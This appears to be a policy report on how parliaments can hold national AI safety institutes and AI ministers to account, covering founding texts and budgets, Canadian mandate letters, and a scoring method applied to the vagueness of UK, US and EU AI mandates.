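India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced an AI safety institute in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet had approved the year before. The government designed the institute as a hub that works through universities and other partners. It allocated about 205 million rupees of the mission's nearly 104 billion, or 0.2%, to the safety strand.

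France went furthest in avoiding a new organisation. Its institute, INESIA, brings together four existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, without creating a legal structure. The national security secretariat, which reports to the prime minister, steers it with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise.

In the table, "none identified" means that public sources showed no such figure, duty or date. A private agreement could still contain one.

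| Institute | Founding text | Host | Budget | Duty to report | Date for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Ministry launch, November 2024; AI Basic Act, Article 12, in force January 2026 | ETRI, a state-funded research institute | None identified for the institute alone | None identified | None identified; director's term ends November 2027 |
| Japan | Prime minister's announcement, December 2023 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None identified | Through the host's yearly evaluation | Host's current goals end March 2028 |
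| Canada | Prime minister's announcement and federal budget, April 2024 | Industry department | About A$50m over five years | None identified | None identified; funding is for five years from 2024 |
| Singapore | Government designation of an existing centre, May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | About A$11m a year | None identified | None identified |
| India | IT minister's announcement, January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, under the IT ministry | None identified for the institute alone | None identified | None identified |
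| France | Government announcement, January 2025 | No single host | None identified | None identified | None identified |
| Australia | Minister's announcement, November 2025; National AI Plan, December 2025 | Industry department | A$29.8m over four years, then A$7.9m a year | None identified; the minister answers in the Senate | None identified |
| United Kingdom | Policy paper, November 2023 | Cabinet Office or science department; official sites differ | £66m a year | None identified | None identified |
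| United States | Commerce Department announcement, November 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Up to US$10m for 2024 | None identified | None identified |
| European Union (AI Office) | Commission decision and AI Act, 2024 | European Commission | Part of the Commission's budget | Commission must evaluate the office and report to Parliament and Council | August 2028, under the Act as passed |

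The Canadian and Singaporean budgets are ADM+S's approximate figures in Australian dollars. ADM+S also estimates that Britain's 2025 spending review allocated around A$460 million to the UK institute, more than fifteen times Australia's four-year total.

The two columns on the right are mostly empty, so a parliamentary committee that wants a report or a review will usually have to ask for one.

### When the institute is part of something else

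Most of the bodies in the table appear to have no legal identity of their own. The Australian one is a branch of a division of the industry department. ETRI lists the Korean institute alongside its laboratories for computing and telecommunications. Such a body normally cannot sign a contract, hold money or be sued in its own name, so its host signs the contracts, holds the money and answers any lawsuits.

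One result is that the institute's performance is hard to judge from the accounts. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026), an article in a Korean technology newspaper, reports figures that a member of the National Assembly had to get from the science ministry. The ministry's draft budget for 2027 is 9.43 trillion won, of which 27.4 billion, or 0.3%, goes to all its work on AI safety and trust. That sum covers work on deepfakes and ethics as well as model testing. Even after a lawmaker's request, readers still cannot tell from the published total what the institute costs or whether it is good value.

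Small items also get little attention. In the list given to Australian senators, the institute is listed just above funding for CSIRO, the national science agency, which receives A$233 million over two years, about sixteen times as much per year as the institute. A senator with ten minutes for questions could reasonably spend them on CSIRO.

The other result is that the minister does the explaining. AAP's *AI on a budget* describes a hearing at which senators heard that the institute would have a fraction of the funding of similar bodies abroad, and the industry minister, Tim Ayres, defended it. In Bovens's terms, the minister is the actor and the Senate is the forum. This has an advantage, because Ayres helps decide the budget and the institute's managers do not. But as a politician he has a reason to praise the institute, so senators would do better to ask officials what its tests had found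 or why a company had refused access. The list they received helps, because it names the head of division responsible for each item.

The task is harder in France, where the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry both steer INESIA, so each could refer a committee to the other.

Being part of a department can also make an institute's documents easier for outsiders to obtain. Australia's freedom of information law covers the institute because it sits within the industry department, and the February paper became public through that law. The host's disclosure log is therefore a good place to look for a mandate, although officials blacked out parts of the Australian papers. A university or company that hosts an institute may not have to release anything comparable.

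### Whether a statute makes the goals clearer

Of the seven countries, only South Korea has an AI law with an article on its institute, and that law has been in force for less than a year. The evidence is limited, but so far the Act does not seem to have made the institute's goals much clearer.

Article 1 of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), in CSET's translation, gives the law several unranked purposes, which are to protect human rights and dignity, help improve the quality of life and strengthen national competitiveness. The institute's director could cite competitiveness to justify helping companies to export, or dignity to justify work on deepfakes. Article 12 is narrower but leaves gaps. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), ITIF, an American technology think tank, urged lawmakers to authorise the institute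 to test AI systems already in use, monitor failures and publish its findings. This was partly an argument about regulation, because ITIF wants the whole Act to rely less on paperwork and more on measured results. Still, if the mandate needs such an amendment, an evaluator cannot tell from it whether an unpublished test counts as a success.

The Act has not guaranteed much permanence either. Article 11 provides for another body, an AI Policy Center, but Seungmin Lee wrote in July 2026, a year and a half after the Act passed, that the ministry had still not dealt with it. So the policy centre did not exist despite having an article, whereas the safety institute had existed before the Act gave it one.

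The law did not bring generous funding either. 박 reports that the ministry planned to spend 224 times as much on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 as on safety and trust, up from 36 times in 2024. The safety budget grew by 36% from the year before, but the performance and infrastructure budget more than doubled. In September, Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026) counted six people doing technical evaluation at the Korean institute, against 34 in the United States and 200 in Britain. It also found the institute well behind Japan's in budget and computing power, although Japan's AI law has no chapter on an institute. Political interest and money probably explain these differences better than legal status does.

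The Korean institute has gained some protection against a quiet change. The ministry would need a vote in the Assembly to delete Article 12, whereas the British and American governments renamed their institutes without a legislative vote. The protection is limited because the ministry still controls the decree and proposes the budget, and can shrink the institute without amending the Act.

The European Union's AI Act does more for accountability than South Korea's law because it sets a date for evaluating the AI Office and requires the result to be reported. South Korea's lawmakers could have included a similar review. They amended their law twice before it took effect, which suggests that the difficulty of changing it was not what stopped them.

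## Using mandate letters to hold AI ministers to account

Ministers answer for most of the institutes in the table above, so a committee also needs to know what each minister was told to achieve. In some parliamentary systems, the prime minister sets this out in a mandate letter. Canada is the most useful example for AI. Justin Trudeau published detailed letters to individual ministers for years. His successor, Mark Carney, appointed the country's first AI minister and then published one short letter to the whole cabinet.

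### How a mandate letter works

In a Westminster system, the form of parliamentary government that Canada, Australia and New Zealand took from Britain, the prime minister chooses ministers and can dismiss them. Political staff and senior officials usually help write the ministers' mandate letters, which the prime minister signs and sends in the weeks after an election or reshuffle. Parliament does not vote on the letters and cannot amend them.

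Mandate letters are not law. Ministers get their powers from statutes and their money from parliament, so a prime minister can ask a minister to do something the minister has no power or budget to do. Courts do not enforce the letters, but the prime minister can, by demoting or dismissing a minister who ignores one. In Bovens's terms, the minister is the actor and the prime minister is the forum, to whom the minister answers. Publishing a letter lets members of parliament, auditors and journalists see what the minister is expected to do, but they have no part in setting those expectations.

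A prime minister can also change the standard a minister is judged by. In February 2017, after dropping a campaign promise to replace Canada's voting system, Trudeau wrote to a new minister of democratic institutions that changing the electoral system would not be in her mandate. A committee that judged her by that letter alone would have missed the broken promise. An evaluator should therefore keep every version of a letter and compare each one with the governing party's election platform.

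### Canada's individual letters, 2015 to 2021

Until 2015, only ministers, the prime minister and some senior civil servants saw the mandate letters, according to The Hill Times' *Carney benches Trudeau’s ‘Hallmark card’ mandate letter format*. Trudeau made them public that year. They contained 289 initiatives, and the government later built a public Mandate Letter Tracker to report on them. By its count, ministers had completed 219, made progress on 65 and stopped pursuing five.

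That is a success rate of 76%, with fewer than 2% abandoned, but the government was assessing its own performance. "Progress made" could describe an initiative that was almost finished or one that had barely begun. The totals also gave minor administrative tasks the same weight as major reforms. Political scientists coordinated from Université Laval assessed a different list, the 353 promises in the Liberals' 2015 election platform, and judged in 2019 that the government had fully kept about half and partly kept about 40%. The lists differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but they give some reason to doubt that three-quarters of the commitments were fully met.

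Trudeau's 2021 letters were long. The one to Chrystia Freeland, the finance minister, listed 51 commitments in more than 3,300 words. Mel Cappe, a former head of the federal public service, told The Hill Times that a finance minister's letter under Trudeau had about 150 priorities, and that a minister with 150 priorities has none. His figure is nearly three times the count in Freeland's letter, but 51 commitments are still a lot for one minister and a clear case of priority ambiguity.

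Trudeau's mandate letters came out on 16 December 2021, about seven weeks after ministers were sworn in. *What the new cabinet's mandate letters reveal about Ottawa's innovation agenda* (Hemmadi and Reevely, 2021) compares them with the Liberal platform, which had promised bills on broadcasting, online harms and payments to news outlets within 100 days, or by 3 February. The letters asked for the online harms bill "as soon as possible" and the news bill "in early 2022". Half of the 100 days had already passed, and the new deadlines were easier to meet.

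The innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, was responsible for AI and was to implement several technology strategies, including a renewed plan for AI. He launched the next phase of the AI strategy in June 2022, so a committee could have marked that commitment as met within months.

The letter was a poorer guide to Champagne's other work. He had told reporters that a new privacy bill was his top priority, yet his letter listed it third, and it was unclear whether the order meant anything. He introduced the bill in June 2022, with rules on AI attached, and it died when Trudeau had Parliament prorogued in January 2025. A tracker that recorded only whether ministers carried out their instructions would have counted this as a success, because Champagne had been asked to introduce legislation and did.

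### One letter for the whole cabinet

Carney appointed Evan Solomon, a former journalist, as Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation on 13 May 2025. In The Hill Times' *Researcher, advocacy group hoping for ‘cabinet co-ordination’ on digital files*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said that observers would have to wait for the mandate letters to find out what the job involved. Under Trudeau, two departments had proposed separate regulators for some of the same problems with online platforms, and he wanted to know which minister would now be in charge.

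On 21 May Carney published the *Mandate Letter* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), a single letter of about 800 words to all 28 ministers, including Solomon. Its seven priorities range from a new relationship with the United States to lower spending on government operations, and none is about AI. Carney mentioned AI only twice, both times before the list of priorities. He wrote that AI and new infrastructure would create careers for Canadians with the right training, and that government must become much more productive "by deploying AI at scale". The letter does not mention Solomon's responsibilities, the Canadian AI Safety Institute or the risks of AI.

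Carney asked each minister to identify "the key goals and measures of success" for evaluating their results. Cabinet committees would monitor progress, and a priorities committee that Carney chairs would oversee them, according to EnergyNow's *MARK CARNEY’S MANDATE LETTER*. Observers told The Hill Times that the ministers' replies would probably stay private.

Solomon may therefore have precise targets that only his colleagues can see. Researchers who study goal ambiguity usually score how vague a public document is and assume that the organisation's goals are just as vague to the people inside it. Under Carney's system, that assumption could be wrong, because the prime minister could be holding Solomon to account quite strictly while Parliament has almost nothing to judge him by.

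The legal documents add little. The Department of Justice Canada's *Order Designating the Department of Industry to Provide Support* (2025), a cabinet order of 3 July 2025, assigned the industry department to support Solomon in carrying out "that Minister's responsibilities" but does not list them. Solomon has no department of his own and relies on one that also serves the industry minister, Mélanie Joly.

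### Ontario's unpublished letters

A committee or journalist might try to obtain Solomon's reply under access to information law, but a case from Ontario suggests this would be difficult. After winning the 2018 election, Premier Doug Ford sent 23 letters to ministers. A Canadian Broadcasting Corporation journalist asked for copies, and the Cabinet Office refused, citing a legal exemption for records that would reveal the substance of cabinet deliberations.

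Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner ordered the government to release the letters, reasoning that the exemption protects discussion among ministers and that the letters recorded the end of the premier's decision-making. Two Ontario courts upheld the order. The Supreme Court of Canada overturned it on 2 February 2024, with all seven judges agreeing on the result. According to the court's *Case in Brief* (2024), Justice Karakatsanis, who wrote for the majority, saw the letters as the start of a fluid process in which the cabinet would form policy.

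This disagreement affects how an evaluator should use any mandate letter. If the commissioner is right that a letter is a decision, it is fair to ask whether the minister carried it out. If the court is right that it is an opening position, which ministers may legitimately talk the premier out of, a dropped promise may be a sign of good debate. Karakatsanis also reasoned that anyone who compared the letters with what the government later did could learn what the cabinet had discussed. But the main reason to want the letters is to make that comparison, which would show whether ministers did what they were told.

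In a commentary, Cappe and Campagnolo agreed with the outcome but warned that the ruling's breadth could upset the balance between effective government and accountability. The ruling interprets Ontario's statute and does not stop a premier or prime minister from publishing letters voluntarily. However, the federal access law also protects cabinet confidences, so Solomon's reply would probably be hard to obtain against the government's wishes.

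### What a committee could do with "deploying AI at scale"

Suppose a parliamentary committee calls Solomon to explain what he has done about Carney's instruction to deploy AI at scale. Carney gave that instruction to the whole cabinet, without defining "scale" or setting a deadline or baseline. BetaKit's *Prime Minister Mark Carney’s mandate letter calls for government to deploy AI* pointed out at the time that he had not explained how AI should change government work. The table shows how well the letter would support some likely questions, and where the committee could find better support.

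| Question for the AI minister | Does the letter support it? | Other documents |
|---|---|---|
| What goals and measures did you propose to the prime minister? | Yes, Carney asked every minister for them | No published reply |
| How have you helped the government to use AI? | Yes, but Carney asked all ministers to contribute | National AI strategy, June 2026 |
| Is the government now using AI at scale? | Only loosely, since there is no threshold | A public register of federal AI systems, without a target |
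| Has AI made the government more productive? | Partly, since productivity is the stated aim but has no measure | Results for individual projects |
| Are businesses adopting AI quickly enough? | No, the instruction concerns government | National AI strategy: 60% of businesses by 2034 |
| Is the Canadian AI Safety Institute doing its job? | No | Industry department's plan and national AI strategy |

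The committee might also have the wrong minister. In June 2026 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat prepared a *Question Period Note* (2026) to help Shafqat Ali answer questions in the House of Commons about AI in the public service. Ali is President of the Treasury Board, which oversees how the government is run. The note's suggested answer began by saying that the government was "exploring areas" where AI could improve services, a modest claim thirteen months after Carney had called for deployment at scale. Solomon could refer the committee to Ali, and Ali could reply that the national AI strategy is Solomon's, so the committee would do better to call them together.

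The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027* is the most useful document on the government's own use of AI, although it came out in March 2025, two months before Carney's letter. Treasury Board officials promised a quarterly tracker of progress and a new centre of expertise to develop ways to measure adoption and its effects. A committee could ask for the latest tracker and for those measures. For example, Transport Canada uses AI to check inbound air cargo for explosives and other threats before take-off, and the share of flights it covers rose from 6% to 100%. The committee would learn much more from a figure like this for every large project than from a list of systems in use.

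Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the industry department that supports Solomon, publishes a plan and presents it to Parliament every year. In its 2026–27 plan, the department stated that its plans align with the mandate letter (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026). Solomon signed the introduction with Joly and two other ministers. The plan sets targets for patent applications (38,759), trademark filings (79,935) and clean technology jobs (230,000), but its indicators for business innovation and confidence in the marketplace include none for AI. The department also expects to have about 614 fewer full-time staff by 2028–29, partly through greater use of digital tools and automation. A committee could reasonably ask how many of those jobs the department expects AI to replace, since the answer would connect Carney's hopes for productivity to the department's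 budget.

#### The 2026 strategy

The largest gap closed in June 2026, when Carney announced a national AI strategy. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *New AI strategy is ‘ready to go’ but delayed by world events* that Solomon had promised it for the first quarter of the year, then blamed the delay on world events and parliamentary business. The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) includes the numbers that the letter lacked, though mainly for the private sector. The government intends to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. It also promises up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and work placements for young people by 2031, and $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, partly so it can conduct "transparent evaluations" of AI models.

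These targets are easier to check than Carney's instruction, but a minister could exploit their loose wording. The 12% figure comes from Statistics Canada and covers businesses that used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. The target is for businesses that "will have adopted AI tools", which could mean much less. Nearly half of small and medium-sized business owners have already experimented with generative AI, so a loose definition of adoption would immediately bring the government most of the way to 60%. The committee should ask Solomon to commit to measuring adoption with the Statistics Canada question for the whole period.

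Timing also makes it hard to hold Solomon to account. To go from 12% to 60% in nine years, adoption must rise by an average of just over five percentage points a year, but businesses' plans pointed to 14.5% by mid-2026. A slow start is common with new technology and does not prove that the policy is failing. But the next federal election is due by October 2029, so Solomon will probably have left the post long before anyone can tell whether the target has been met. The strategy has no yearly adoption milestones that a committee could use to judge him sooner.

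The wording of the job targets also protects the government, because creating 20,000 jobs would be consistent with a promise of "up to 90,000". For the wider economy, the strategy gives a figure of "up to 250,000" new jobs in one place and "over 250,000" in another, and a committee could ask which the government means.

The strategy contains much less on the government's own use of AI, which was the subject of Carney's instruction. Its two key actions are an Office of Digital Transformation to speed up the buying and delivery of AI systems, and a fellowship programme to bring technical experts into government. Neither has a number or a date. Andrews (2026), in *New national AI strategy promises more use of the technology*, noted that there was no launch date for the office and no detail on how it would operate. More than a year after the letter, Solomon had a measurable goal for business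 use of AI but only a general one for government use, although ministers control government use far more directly.

### Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom

Australian prime ministers send their ministers similar instructions, called charter letters, which federal governments normally keep confidential. Some state governments are more open, and Queensland publishes its ministers' letters. In New Zealand, Christopher Luxon's government relied on government-wide action plans, published every three months from 2024, and nine targets for 2030 on matters such as hospital waiting times, school attendance and violent crime. The targets were easy to check because they were numerical, but none concerned AI.

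British prime ministers have occasionally published letters to ministers. Tony Blair did so after a reshuffle in 2006, and Public Finance's *Talking the talk* (2006) described this as the first time that secretaries of state had been given explicit public objectives, though in "fairly general terms". David Cameron later wrote to the cabinet only about releasing public data. The UK government's *Letter to Cabinet Ministers on transparency and open data* included commitments to publish data on the health service, schools, criminal courts and transport. Anyone could check whether the data appeared, so a narrow letter like this is easier to use to hold ministers to account than a general one.

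Andy Burnham's government set out its broad aims in a cabinet statement on 31 July 2026. Three senior ministers, rather than Burnham, then wrote a letter to all ministers dated 7 September, *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (UK government, 2026). They urged colleagues to be bold and take responsibility for acting, which is hard to turn into a question for any particular minister.

The clearest public instructions to Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for AI since 20 July 2026, are on the UK government's page *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*. It lists nine subjects under the new business and science department, including semiconductors, robotics and AI policy, and five under the Cabinet Office, including the AI Security Institute and the use of AI in the public sector. It sets no objectives for them, so a committee can use the list to establish that Narayan must answer for the institute,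 but not what he is supposed to make it achieve.

The list also leaves some questions about who is responsible unanswered. The government had abolished the science department where Narayan previously worked, and The Next Web's *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* noted that his online safety brief had moved elsewhere, which left the boundaries of his role undecided. Narayan still pointed to online safety measures in his October speech. This may have been fair, since he had worked on the subject before July, but a committee could not tell from the list whether to ask him about it.

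The new AI Taskforce has a confusing chain of command. According to the Cabinet Office, Narayan leads it and Lord Vallance chairs it. The taskforce reports to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, who is Britain's most senior civil servant, while Vallance reports directly to the prime minister. The government wants to learn from the Covid-19 Vaccines Taskforce, which it described as having "clear accountability to the Prime Minister". But if the AI Taskforce disappointed, Narayan, Vallance and Romeo could blame one another. The UK government has published Romeo's objectives for 2026–27, which include holding the heads of departments to account for delivering the prime minister's agenda. The public therefore has a clearer account of what the government expects from Romeo than of what it expects from the minister.

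### AI ministers in France and the United Arab Emirates

Governments outside the Westminster tradition also face the problem of writing down what an AI minister is for. Lin notes in *Canada appoints first AI minister* that the United Arab Emirates appointed the world's first. Omar Al Olama took the post in 2017, and the government later published an AI strategy running to 2031. The country's parliamentary body, the Federal National Council, can question ministers but cannot remove them. Even a precise mandate would therefore mainly help the rulers who appointed the minister, and the public would have to rely on those rulers' judgement.

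France also had a senior AI post before Britain did. French governments define ministers' responsibilities in decrees published in the official journal, which have a legal force that Canadian letters lack. Like Narayan's list, though, the decrees normally cover areas of responsibility and not results. Nicolas Sarkozy tried to add results when he was president. He published letters to his ministers in 2007, and the following year his government worked with a consultancy on indicators for judging the ministers. The experiment shows that governments outside the Westminster system can also publish instructions with measures attached, although the president or prime minister would still do the judging.

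### Central control and checkable promises

Critics of detailed public letters argue that they concentrate power in the prime minister's office. Percy Downe, a senator who was once chief of staff to Prime Minister Jean Chrétien, told The Hill Times that the office becomes a bottleneck when ministers have to run every decision through it. On this view, Carney's short letter gives ministers room to act. Scott Reid, a former communications director to Prime Minister Paul Martin, suggested in an article quoted in the same report that a single letter may instead imply that the prime minister is the only minister who counts.

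Both arguments can be right, because a list of 51 instructions limits a minister's choices, while one general letter makes it harder for a minister to show that a task is theirs. But the length and detail of the instructions, and how closely the prime minister's staff enforce them, matter more to a prime minister's control than publication, which is probably not its source. Prime ministers could issue instructions and dismiss ministers when the letters were secret, and Carney can still do both.

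Cappe's objection is more serious. He argued that a prime minister needs a private way to tell a minister that they are "out of line", and that the negotiated letter each minister writes back serves this purpose. Parliament and the public can hold the government as a whole to account using the speech that opens Parliament or the general letter. Brian Klunder, a former ministerial adviser, said they can also use budgets. These sources work well enough for tax cuts or housing, but they worked badly for AI in Canada, where the general letter gave the AI minister no task of his own and the strategy with the numbers came more than a year after his appointment.

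Cappe, Downe, Klunder and Reid all served in the Chrétien or Martin governments, when mandate letters were confidential. They know how private instructions work in practice, but they may prefer the system they were used to. Their evidence is experience and opinion, and none of them compared how ministers performed under public and private letters.

Trudeau's letters let the public check some promises. Anyone could see that Champagne was supposed to renew the AI plan, and could compare the deadlines in the letters with those in the platform. The weakness was that the government judged its own results. The weakness of Carney's approach is that outsiders cannot see the measures of success, if any exist.

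A compromise would be to publish only the goals and measures from each minister's reply and keep the rest of the exchange private. The prime minister could still criticise a minister in confidence, and ministers could still choose how to meet the goals. Solomon could no longer change his measures quietly, and a committee could start by asking for his results instead of what his job is.

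## Measuring how vague a mandate is

Almost anyone would call "deploying AI at scale" a vague instruction, but it is harder to decide whether it is vaguer than the UK institute's mission or an EU law with dozens of duties. First impressions are unreliable because long legal texts look precise even when they aren't. A scoring procedure at least makes evaluators identify the words they consider vague. Chun and Rainey's four measures are the obvious starting point, but they were designed for agencies that write regulations and publish yearly targets.

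### Why the original measures do not fit

Chun and Rainey measure directive ambiguity as pages of rules per page of law. This ratio is undefined for the UK institute, which has neither rules nor a statute. The South Korean institute has a statute but writes no regulations, so its ratio is zero. A ratio of zero indicates a perfectly clear mandate, but Article 12 of the Korean Act leaves a great deal open.

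The ratio would be misleading for the EU's AI Office. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, removed or narrowed several of the European Commission's powers to adopt implementing acts, the detailed rules made under an EU law. Fewer rules would lower the ratio without making the remaining duties any clearer.

The readability formula works no better. The sentence that contains the UK mission scores about 16 on the Fog index, and the US institute's first goal, "Advance the science of AI safety", scores 2.4, but the American goal is no clearer about what the institute should do.

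Evaluators can instead judge whether officials could read a goal and know what to do and for whom, which the page count was supposed to reveal. These judgements are somewhat less consistent than page counts, but they measure vagueness more directly.

### A procedure that another reader can repeat

1. Save a dated copy of the text that sets the mandate.
2. Split it into goals, one for each numbered or lettered item, or one for each sentence if the text has no list. Include only what the body "will" or "shall" do, and leave out examples and anything it "may" or "could" do.
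3. Answer the questions in the table for each goal, using only that goal's own wording.
4. For each kind of ambiguity, add up the points and divide by the number of goals. The result runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (vague).

| Kind of ambiguity | Question | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Would two readers agree on what counts as meeting the goal? | 1 if not |
| Directive | Does the goal include an action and an addressee? | 0.5 for each one missing |
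| Evaluative | Does it include a measure of results and a date? | 0.5 for each one missing |
| Priority | Does the text rank it against the other goals? | 1 if not |

An evaluator can test whether a goal's meaning is clear by listing ten things the body has done or might do and asking two people, separately, whether each would count towards the goal. If they disagree on more than two, the meaning is unclear.

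An action is something an outsider could verify that the body did, such as testing a model or publishing guidance. Verbs like "support", "promote", "advance" and "facilitate" count only if the text specifies how. The addressee is whoever the action is directed at, such as a company or a ministry. It has to exclude somebody, so "humanity" doesn't count.

A measure must concern results, so the number of models tested does not qualify. A date must be a deadline, not the day a power begins. A numbered list counts as a ranking only if the text makes clear that the order matters. A text with only one goal gets 0 for priority because it has nothing to rank.

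The scores below are illustrative. The author assigned them alone and had to guess whether two readers would agree, a weaker method than asking two readers.

### The British and American goals

The UK institute's 2023 mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" when AI advances quickly and unexpectedly. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology defined eight terms in the founding paper, including "sociotechnical", but not "surprise". Elsewhere in the paper, the department wrote that the UK and the world should not be "caught off guard" and that testing could act as an early warning system, but these phrases mostly restate the mission.

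Readers interpreted the mission differently. On launch day, Donelan (2023) used the word "minimise" in a letter to the chair of a House of Lords committee, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. In its press release that day, the UK government wrote that the mission was to "prevent" surprise, a much harder standard, since a single surprise would mean failure. In the same release, the head of the trade association techUK welcomed the institute's "three clear objectives", meaning its three functions of testing, research and sharing information. Six months later the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that its goal was "to measure risks at the frontier".

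These versions can lead to opposite verdicts. If the institute measured a danger accurately but ministers first heard of it from a newspaper, the institute would have met Hogarth's goal but not Donelan's. The mission therefore gets a full point for unclear meaning. It also includes no action, measure or date, and no addressee narrower than humanity.

The American goals come from a strategic vision that Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, released on 21 May 2024. *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, a page from NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute, lists three of them.

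| Goal | Mission | Directive | Evaluative | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: minimise surprise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| US: "Advance the science of AI safety" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| US: "Articulate, demonstrate, and disseminate the practices of AI safety" | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| US: "Support institutions, communities, and coordination around AI safety" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second American goal is the least vague of the three because an outsider could check whether the institute had published or demonstrated a practice, though the goal doesn't specify for whom. "Support" in the third could mean money, advice or attending meetings. The department complained in the vision that the field lacked standard metrics for the most advanced AI, but the three goals have no metric either. The vision also outlined the institute's planned steps, and an evaluator scoring those steps would probably find less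 directive ambiguity.

### The tasks of the EU AI Office

The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) sets out the Office's tasks. The European Commission adopted it before the AI Act had passed so that it could start preparing to apply the law. The Act has only a short statement of the Office's purpose. *Article 64*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to develop EU "expertise and capabilities" in AI through the Office. Elsewhere the Act defines the Office by referring to the decision, which is the best single list of the Office's tasks.

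Articles 2 and 3 of the decision contain 19 lettered tasks. The scoring leaves out the provisions on whom the Office should work with, which mostly repeat or elaborate on those tasks. None of the tasks has a measure of results or a deadline, and the Commission did not rank them, so each gets a full point for evaluative ambiguity and another for priority ambiguity. The table shows the other two scores.

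| Task, in brief | Mission | Directive | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute to the EU's approach to international AI initiatives | 1 | 0.5 | Action |
| Help foster Commission policies that reap AI's benefits | 1 | 0.5 | Action |
| Support faster development and use of trustworthy AI | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Monitor AI markets and technologies | 0 | 0.5 | Addressee |
| Develop tools and benchmarks for testing general-purpose models | 0 | 0.5 | Addressee |
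| Monitor how providers apply the rules on those models | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Monitor unforeseen risks, including by responding to expert alerts | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Investigate possible breaches and help prepare Commission decisions | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Ensure full coordination with enforcement of other EU laws | 1 | 0.5 | Action |
| Support rules on banned and high-risk AI, including through databases for national authorities | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
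| Help the Commission prepare decisions and detailed rules | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Facilitate uniform application of the Act | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Help the Commission prepare guidance | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Help the Commission with technical standards | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Help national authorities run sandboxes (supervised trials of new AI) | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Conduct reviews and prepare reports on the Act | 0 | 0.5 | Addressee |
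| Coordinate an effective governance system | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Provide staff support for the AI Board and expert panels | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Encourage codes of practice and monitor them | 0 | 0.5 | Addressee |
| **Total** | **7** | **5.5** | |

The task of monitoring "unforeseen risks" is the nearest European equivalent of minimising surprise, and it is just as vague, since people will disagree about what anyone should have foreseen. But the Office has a starting point, because it must respond to alerts from a panel of scientists.

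The next table combines the results. The averages come from unrounded figures.

| Text | Mission | Directive | Evaluative | Priority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK mission, 2023 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1.00 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1.00 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1.00 | 0 ÷ 1 = 0.00 | 0.75 |
| US goals, 2024 | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 | 2.5 ÷ 3 = 0.83 | 3 ÷ 3 = 1.00 | 3 ÷ 3 = 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EU tasks, 2024 | 7 ÷ 19 = 0.37 | 5.5 ÷ 19 = 0.29 | 19 ÷ 19 = 1.00 | 19 ÷ 19 = 1.00 | 0.66 |

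The comparison is a little unfair to the two institutes. As *AI Safety Institutes* points out, the AI Office is primarily a regulator, and precise tasks are easier to write for a body that enforces a law than for one that investigates something not yet well understood. The two European tasks closest to an institute's work, developing benchmarks and monitoring unforeseen risks, average 0.69. That is close to the figure for all 19, though two tasks are too few to prove much.

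### The legal duty to evaluate the AI Office

The Office has a stronger guarantee of scrutiny than either institute, even though its tasks include no measures of success. *Article 112* of the AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's website, requires the Commission to evaluate the Office's functioning by 2 August 2028. The Commission must also consider whether the Office has sufficient powers and whether to upgrade it and give it more resources. It must then report to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

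The Commission will be evaluating itself, because the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* makes the AI Office a "function" of the Commission, and the Act's references to the Office mean the Commission. The evaluation also starts from questions about whether the Office needs more power and money, and no provision sets a standard for judging whether it has used the power and money it already has well.

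The Commission's duty to evaluate the Office is narrower than some of its other duties in Article 112. The Commission must review the whole Act by 2029 and every four years after that, and publish its reports, but it has to evaluate the Office only once, and the paragraph requiring that evaluation does not require publication. It must take into account the findings of Parliament and the Council, however, so a parliamentary committee could send in its own assessment of the Office before the Commission finishes.

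The July 2026 amendments did not change Article 112 but gave the evaluators more to examine. The amendments came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Office now has sole responsibility for supervising many AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and the law entitles it to "adequate resources", a term the evaluators will have to interpret for themselves.

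Another new duty will be easier to check. When a national authority asks the Office to look into a suspected breach, the Office must say within four months whether it intends to act and, if not, why. This duty specifies an action, an addressee and a deadline, so it would score 0 for mission and directive ambiguity and 0.5 for evaluative ambiguity. Anyone with the correspondence could check whether the Office replied on time, though its decision might still be bad.

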